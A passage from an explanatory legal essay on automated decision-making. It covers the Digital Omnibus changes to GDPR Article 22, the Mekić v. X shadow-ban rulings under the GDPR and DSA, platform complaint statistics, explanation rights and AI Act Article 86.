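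Under the current Article 22, the company would struggle to show that fully automating the suspension was necessary for the contract, because it could easily have had someone check the case first. If no other exception applies, the suspension is unlawful from the start, even if the customer never complains.

Under the Commission's version, the fact that an employee could have made the decision would no longer count against the company, but the company would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the CJEU interpreted the same requirement in another article of the GDPR to mean "objectively indispensable". A car-sharing company may well need to exclude dangerous drivers, but suspending a driver for a week without asking about the three stops is harder to justify, so the company could still lose.

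In the UK, the company could suspend her automatically if it had an ordinary legal basis for using the data, informed her and offered her a human review. It would not have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract.

She could ask for that review under all three rules. If the company took two days to answer, she would already have spent €80 on taxis. An employee who phoned her before the suspension could have learned about the deer before she spent any of that money.

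The result would be different for someone who drives for a platform such as Uber, because the Platform Work Directive requires a human decision regardless of any change to Article 22. But independent drivers could lose another protection. The package would repeal the older regulation that gives business users of platforms the right to receive reasons and to complain. The Presidency's February text would have kept that regulation's rules on suspensions and complaints only until the end of 2032. In April, the Presidency proposed amending the regulation instead of repealing it.

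The new contract rule would not help a city that sends fines either, because a fine is not based on a contract. The proposal would mainly benefit employers outside platform work and companies that impose sanctions on their customers.

### Certainty, cost and protection

The Commission's main argument is legal certainty. A person could in principle make almost any decision, so a very strict reading of the contract exception would leave almost nothing of it. That is a good reason to clarify the law, but the Working Party did not read the exception that strictly, as its example of mass job applications shows. The proposal goes further than the Commission's argument requires, because it drops the comparison with human review as well as ruling out the extreme reading.

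The other argument for the amendment is lower cost. According to Rijo, the Commission says the package will save €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers rules on everything from cookies to cyberattack reporting, so it is weak evidence about Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council in October, also promised lower compliance costs and more competitiveness.

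For the car-sharing company, the saving would be small. At €45 an hour for labour, checking one suspension costs €7.50. A wrong suspension costs this customer €280, so the check is worth its cost overall if it prevents at least one such mistake in every 37 suspensions. But the customer bears the cost of a mistake, so the company has little reason to pay for checks voluntarily. This seems to me the strongest argument for a legal rule.

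Digital rights groups object to the whole approach. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes Article 22 as a key GDPR safeguard and calls on the EU to reject the entire package. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal weakens workers' data protection rights, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles by the news site netzpolitik.org. It also notes that the Commission made the proposal without a comprehensive impact assessment.

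Part of the concern about workers is about evidence. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse or charge for a request for personal data if someone abused the right to make one "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, which a company could have argued was one of those other purposes. The Presidency's February text would instead require the company to demonstrate an "abusive intention", which is a stricter test.

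The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS delivered a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. White reports that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. That definition would also affect Article 22, which does not apply to data outside the GDPR. An authority has to identify people to fine them, so its data would still be personal, but a company that scores pseudonymised files for others might escape the rule.

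Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said that any changes should "actually clarify obligations" and maintain a high level of protection. Replacing the right in Article 22 with a list does poorly by that standard, because it would add little clarity and could start a new argument about how broadly to read the list.

### From the article to the preamble

The member states negotiate in the Council of the EU, where the country holding the Presidency drafts compromise texts. The first text, dated 20 February 2026, no longer contained the proposal to weaken Article 22, according to EDRi.

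In the April version, part of the idea survived in recital 38 of the preamble, which still explained that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. The Presidency's explanatory note for that version, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that Article 22 keeps its structure as a prohibition with limited exemptions, as several delegations had demanded. The Presidency had also considered the joint opinion again before writing this version. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the recital's explanation and restates people's right not to be subject to automated decisions.

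A recital cannot override an article, but it can influence how courts read one. The CJEU relied partly on the GDPR's preamble when it gave "decision" a broad meaning in the SCHUFA case. Under the May draft, the car-sharing company would face almost the same Article 22 as today and could cite recital 38 in its defence. The outcome would be harder to predict than under either the current law or the Commission's version, even though the reform is meant to increase legal certainty.

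Supporters of the reform were also unhappy. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the Council was producing a reform that "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves more power to regulators. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv wrote in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

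The Council had planned to agree on its position in June but, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first. The May draft was a working text, so the wording on Article 22 may have changed by October.

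Parliament has moved more slowly. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In October, Ströbele Romero described the political camps as still far apart in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

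Parliament must adopt its position before it can start negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in the EU in its 2016 wording.

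## Complaint procedures: content moderation on X and the rights of affected people

The reforms in London and Brussels concern when software may decide. Someone who has already been sanctioned has the more practical problem of finding out what happened and getting the decision reversed. Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate in Leiden, had to do this after the social media platform X hid his account from search results.

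### A post about scanning chats

On 11 October 2023, Mekić posted about a European plan to scan the chats of hundreds of millions of people to catch a relatively small number of criminals. The post linked to a news article and contained the word *kinderporno*, Dutch for child pornography. According to the Amsterdam District Court (2024), X's detection system flagged the post as a possible breach of the company's rules against child abuse. The system then restricted the account, hiding it and its posts from searches.

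X did not tell Mekić about the restriction, and he learned of it from people who could no longer find him. Leiden University's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025) calls the measure a shadow ban, a restriction that other users may notice but the affected user does not. On 13 October, Mekić asked X for all the personal data it held in connection with the ban. Two days later, he also asked which automated decisions X had made, what logic it had used, what consequences the decisions had, and how he could challenge them.

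On 16 October, X reviewed the restriction, concluded that it was wrong and lifted it, again without telling Mekić. In November, it replied to his questions by pointing to parts of its privacy policy. He went to court three days later. X did not tell him which post had caused the restriction until January 2024.

### Programmed by people, decided by software

X argued in court that the decision was not automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this on 4 July 2024, because the system had selected posts containing certain words and restricted accounts on that basis without human intervention. This must be right, since people configure all software, and on X's argument Article 22 would cover almost nothing.

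The court counted human intervention only once someone with the authority to change the restriction had reviewed it and considered all the relevant data. In Mekić's case, that happened five days after the software imposed the restriction. Uber's temporary blocks also took effect without such a review.

The court also found that the restriction could significantly affect Mekić. He used the account to present himself professionally, so it mattered for his work that people could not find him. The court added that X might have reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, and that he might then have had trouble entering the United States. X denied reporting him, and the court itself found too little evidence that it had, so the argument about his work is the better one, though five days is a short time.

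Mekić had asked for information, and the order did not declare the restriction on his account unlawful. The court accepted that X may restrict an account while it investigates a post. But X should have told him about the restriction when it imposed it, and explained the next steps and possible consequences, so that he could challenge it.

X had one month to provide:

- a complete copy of his personal data, with enough context to check whether X had used them lawfully;
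- the factors behind the restriction, in enough detail for him to understand and contest it;
- any reputation scores and labels attached to his account; and
- his entries in Guano, X's chronological record of every action taken on an account.

X had denied using reputation scores and labels, but Mekić had screenshots of labels on accounts, and the court found the denial unconvincing. The court refused his request about a suspected blacklist because he had only press reports and his own experience as evidence. People who want to know what a company has recorded about them may therefore need some evidence that the record exists before a judge will order the company to show it.

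### Two and a half years for a five-day restriction

X would owe Mekić €4,000 for each day of delay. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X gave him some information on 14 and 22 August 2024. X also released the Guano notes, but blacked out large parts as trade secrets, and it appealed. By March 2025 it was back in court to stop the penalty.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges read the unredacted notes and assessed X's objections to disclosure section by section. X claimed that users could exploit its content labels to evade moderation, but could not explain how showing this user his own labels would help anyone do so. Its advertising labels revealed a level of reliability, not the system's logic. The spam labels were few and partly outdated.

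X won on two points. It could leave out the names of employees, in which Mekić had no interest anyway. It could also give only the dates of automated actions, which were enough for Mekić, and leave out the exact times, because people who run bots could use them to work out how fast X's systems respond.

State secretary Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the ruling applies existing law to one case and does not reinterpret it. She also wrote that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, and that it would be up to Mekić to enforce the ruling if X still failed to comply. She agreed that people should be able to use the right of access whatever their legal knowledge or means, but this was hard even for Mekić. He was writing a PhD on automated decision-making and represented himself before the District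 Court, and the process still took two and a half years.

He had also asked a regulator to act against X. According to ACM's *Afwijzing handhavingsverzoek* (2024), the Dutch consumer and markets authority received the request on 16 October 2023 and refused it in March 2024. Van Bruggen explained that the authority considers how harmful the conduct is and how effectively it can act, and that a pending civil case can count against a request. Someone who goes to court as a precaution may therefore lose the regulator's help.

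### The Digital Services Act and its three steps

Mekić was more successful under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services. In a separate small-claims case, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on 5 July that X had also violated this law. X had hidden his account from search suggestions without telling him and had failed to set up a single point of contact for users. Golunova (2024) summarises both orders in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, wrote that he knew of no earlier ruling on shadow bans, or award of damages, under the DSA.

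The DSA procedure begins with a statement of reasons. A platform that removes a post, hides it or suspends an account must normally tell the user what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. X argued that this duty did not cover Mekić's case because it had hidden his whole account, not just a post. The court disagreed, and X's three later messages to him did not make up for the missing explanation.

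The user then has at least six months to file a complaint with the platform, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A platform may therefore let software alone remove a post, subject to Article 22 of the GDPR if the effect is serious enough, but not reject the complaint. The word "solely" causes the same difficulty here as in the GDPR. "Supervision" is fairly loose, so a platform might argue that one employee can supervise a thousand rejections at once.

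A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, usually for free or for a small fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. Users can also go to court at any stage. The smallest platforms are exempt from the rules on complaints and out-of-court disputes.

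### How often platforms change their minds

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. According to the European Commission, users have challenged 165 million decisions through internal complaints since these rules took effect, and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, or about 50 million. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million challenged decisions, or 39 percent, in the second half of 2025. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these complaints. The figures come from the platforms themselves.

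The figures cover only contested decisions, like the success rate of Dutch parking objections, so they do not mean that 39 percent of all moderation decisions are wrong. Still, the second look changes many outcomes. Some of these changes will correct mistakes, while others may reflect leniency or context that the user supplied.

The companies could afford a real review of every complaint. At one minute each, the 45.3 million complaints would take 755,000 hours to review, or roughly 950 full-time jobs for half a year, spread over some of the largest companies in the world.

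The out-of-court bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. Demand has grown since. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, with nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first. The centre covers six platforms, but not X.

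Appeals Centre Europe, an independent reviewer, disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could review the disputed post or account. But the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the centre could do so in fewer than 3,000 of its more than 10,000 decisions. A decision in the user's favour also does not guarantee that the platform will carry it out. By August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the centre's decisions in the cases where it responded, according to RTÉ.

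X's own complaint system is under investigation in Ireland, where the company has its European head office. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, wants to know whether people who report a post learn the outcome and can appeal if X leaves the post up, and whether the system is easy to find and use. Elon Musk and X Holdings challenged the investigation, partly because it treated them as possible providers of the platform alongside X's Irish company. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that a judge let the investigation proceed in November 2026. Musk and X Holdings can return to court if the investigation goes against them.

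### After a decision by software alone

The DSA's complaint rules cover only online platforms. For other automated individual decisions, the GDPR provides for the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22(3) grants these rights directly only if the decision is based on a contract or on consent. If it is based on a statute, the statute has to provide them. If the city in the bus lane example had a statute that allowed fully automatic fines and included these rights, the owner of the grey car could exercise all three under that statute.

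Human intervention means that a reviewer with the authority to cancel the fine examines the case afresh, rather than only confirming that the software worked as intended. The woman who was fined must be able to give her view before the new decision, since she is the one who knows about the ambulance. To contest the fine, she needs an answer that addresses what she said, not an email repeating that her plate was not in the register.

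The GDPR gives organisations one month to respond to a request under Article 22, and they can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. That may be acceptable for a €100 fine, at least if the person fined does not have to pay in the meantime, but it is far too long for someone who has lost access to their work. If X had taken a month to review Mekić's restriction, he would have been invisible in searches for about six times as long as he was.

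The right to contest also does not define what counts as a good argument. A user often has only the platform's own terms to cite, whereas a driver can cite the traffic rules. In a Belgian case about a shadow ban by Meta, summarised by IRIS Merlin (2025), the appeal court held that the user could not directly invoke freedom of expression against a company. That freedom could still influence what good faith required of Meta under its contract with him.

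### Explaining a refused phone contract

A person can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The GDPR therefore gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they ask for their data, as Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) sets out. The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, gave her some information but not enough to understand the result. This information suggested that her credit was good.

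The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every computing step would not meet that standard, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. In Mekić's case, X could hypothetically have written: "The system restricted your account because your post contained this word. It would not have done so without it." This short explanation would reveal very little about the rest of the system.

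The ruling does not give anyone a right to the algorithm itself. Mekić had not asked for X's, and the District Court remarked that he had no right to it. Trade secrets can limit the explanation further, but the company cannot decide this alone. It must submit the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal essentially did this when it read the unredacted Guano notes. National law cannot generally exclude access to trade secrets in advance.

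The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) has since drafted guidance on such explanations. It was open for consultation until 26 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). The AP suggests explaining a decision in layers. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a person would first see a short overview of the decision, its consequences, their rights and the data that mattered most, and could then click through to a more detailed explanation of their own case.

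### How a human reviewer can reduce someone's rights

These protections apply only to solely automated decisions. If a person really made the decision, neither the prohibition in Article 22 nor the three safeguards apply. On the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's reading in the Uber case, there is also no right to an explanation of the logic. The UK's new safeguards likewise apply only when the decision is solely automated.

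Under Article 22, an organisation that leaves the decision to software owes the affected person a proper human review on request. If an employee takes a brief but genuine look before the decision, Article 22 requires no further review. The affected person then gets less human attention than if software had decided alone and she had requested a review.

Legally, a token human review leaves the safeguards in place, but the owner of the grey car does not know how long anyone looked at her photograph. To use the safeguards, she first has to dispute the claim that a human made the decision. The three Uber drivers succeeded in this only on appeal. Some reviews are good enough for a court even though the reviewer misses the ambulance. The paradox does the most harm in these cases, because she cannot restore her rights even with perfect evidence.

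Here is her €100 fine under both routes, assuming that the city is Dutch and that a court would accept the employee's quick look as a real decision:

| What she can demand | Software alone, under a statute | Employee approves after a quick look |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the software's logic under the GDPR | Yes | No, on the Uber court's reading |
| The three safeguards for automated decisions: human intervention, a chance to give her view and a right to contest | Only through the authorising law, which must provide them | No |
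| Copy of her data, including the photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Objection under administrative law | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Probably not | Probably not |

The right to an explanation may be broader than the table suggests. The GDPR requires information about automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22, about its logic. Metikoš points out that scholars have long disagreed about whether the provision also covers other automated decision-making. SCHUFA supports another argument, because a score can itself be the automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The owner could try to argue that the flag was the decision and that the employee merely carried it out.

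### Objections, access and Article 86

For public fines, the objection procedure is the best answer to the paradox. Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, the authority must reconsider the whole decision, whether software or an employee made it. The person can normally see the file and explain her side at a hearing, though in tax cases, including parking fines, she has to ask for the hearing. A majority of those who hear her must have had no part in preparing the decision. These rules are more specific than anything in Article 22(3), and they largely close the gap for the owner of the grey car. But an objection does not normally suspend the decision, so she may still have to pay first.

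No such procedure exists for most decisions by companies. The car-sharing customer who braked for deer, for example, may be suspended after an employee glances at her file for half a minute. If a court accepts that the employee made the decision, the customer has no right to a second review under Article 22 and no authority she can object to. She can sue for breach of contract, but that is hardly worthwhile over a week's suspension. Platform workers and social media users are better off because specific laws give them review procedures. The DSA avoids the paradox because its complaint rules apply whether software or a person made the first decision.

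The general right of access still applies in every case. The Guano ruling makes this right more valuable because it confirms that internal notes and labels can be personal data that a company must disclose. The car-sharing customer could ask for the braking data and any note the employee made. If the note only repeats the software's finding, it might help her show that no person really made the decision. But giving her a copy of her data does not oblige the company to reconsider anything, and the copy may arrive a month later, after she has already spent €280 on taxis.

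Article 86 of the AI Act addresses part of the problem more directly. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so an organisation cannot escape the duty by adding an employee. But three conditions apply:

- the organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
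- the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect; and
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

A driver removed from a platform because of a fraud score could use this right, as could someone who loses a benefit or a loan. Parking fines, traffic fines and content moderation are not in the annex. EU or national law can also make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Most importantly, it gives people a right to an explanation, not a new decision, so an organisation could explain clearly why it suspended someone and still leave the suspension in place.

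The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The postponement to December 2027 covers the main rules on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so on a literal reading it seems to apply already. However, the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among the postponed rules, so an organisation can argue that the right covers no systems until then. Anyone who needs an explanation before December 2027 would do better to rely on the GDPR as well.

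### What a complaint should set in motion

The reviewer who handles a complaint should not be the one who approved the sanction, and should ideally form a view before seeing the earlier decision. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of the mistakes that are visible in a file. A second reviewer who judges independently would reduce the share of missed mistakes to 4 percent, but one who trusts the first decision would leave it at 20 percent. The new reviewer also needs new information, because even independent reviewers cannot see what the file leaves out, such as an ambulance that is not in the photograph.

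Both the owner and the reviewer therefore need the evidence. The owner should get the photograph and the reason for the fine with the notice, because a GDPR request could take a month and she has only six weeks to object. The reviewer needs the full file, including any video, and whatever the owner sends in. Appeals Centre Europe's experience shows that this can easily fail, even in a procedure designed to be independent.

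Payment should wait until the authority has decided. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a six-week delay on a €100 fine costs the city only 46 cents, and a driver with money in the bank would gain no more than that by objecting without a reason. The delay matters much more to someone who has to borrow the €100. Some people will use the time to avoid paying altogether, but the city runs that risk with any fine it sends by post.

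An account suspension is harder to put on hold, because the suspected conduct may be dangerous. X had a reasonable argument for acting quickly against possible child abuse material. In such cases, the organisation should tell the person at once and have someone review the restriction within hours, without waiting for a complaint. People cannot complain about a shadow ban they don't know about, and nobody can give Mekić back the readers lost in those five days.

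A successful complaint should also lead the company to correct its system. X's filter reacted to certain words, so it could presumably have flagged other people who wrote about the same European plan. X told Mekić that it had safeguards for journalists and researchers and was adjusting them to prevent similar incidents. Outsiders could check such claims more easily if companies recorded why each complaint succeeded and how often the same reason came up.

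Suppose a city wrongly fines 200 drivers because its register is outdated, and one in five objects. If the city handles only the objections, it cancels 40 fines and keeps €16,000 from the other 160 drivers. If it checks its records for the same error after the third or fourth successful objection, it can correct the register and refund everyone, including those who didn't object.
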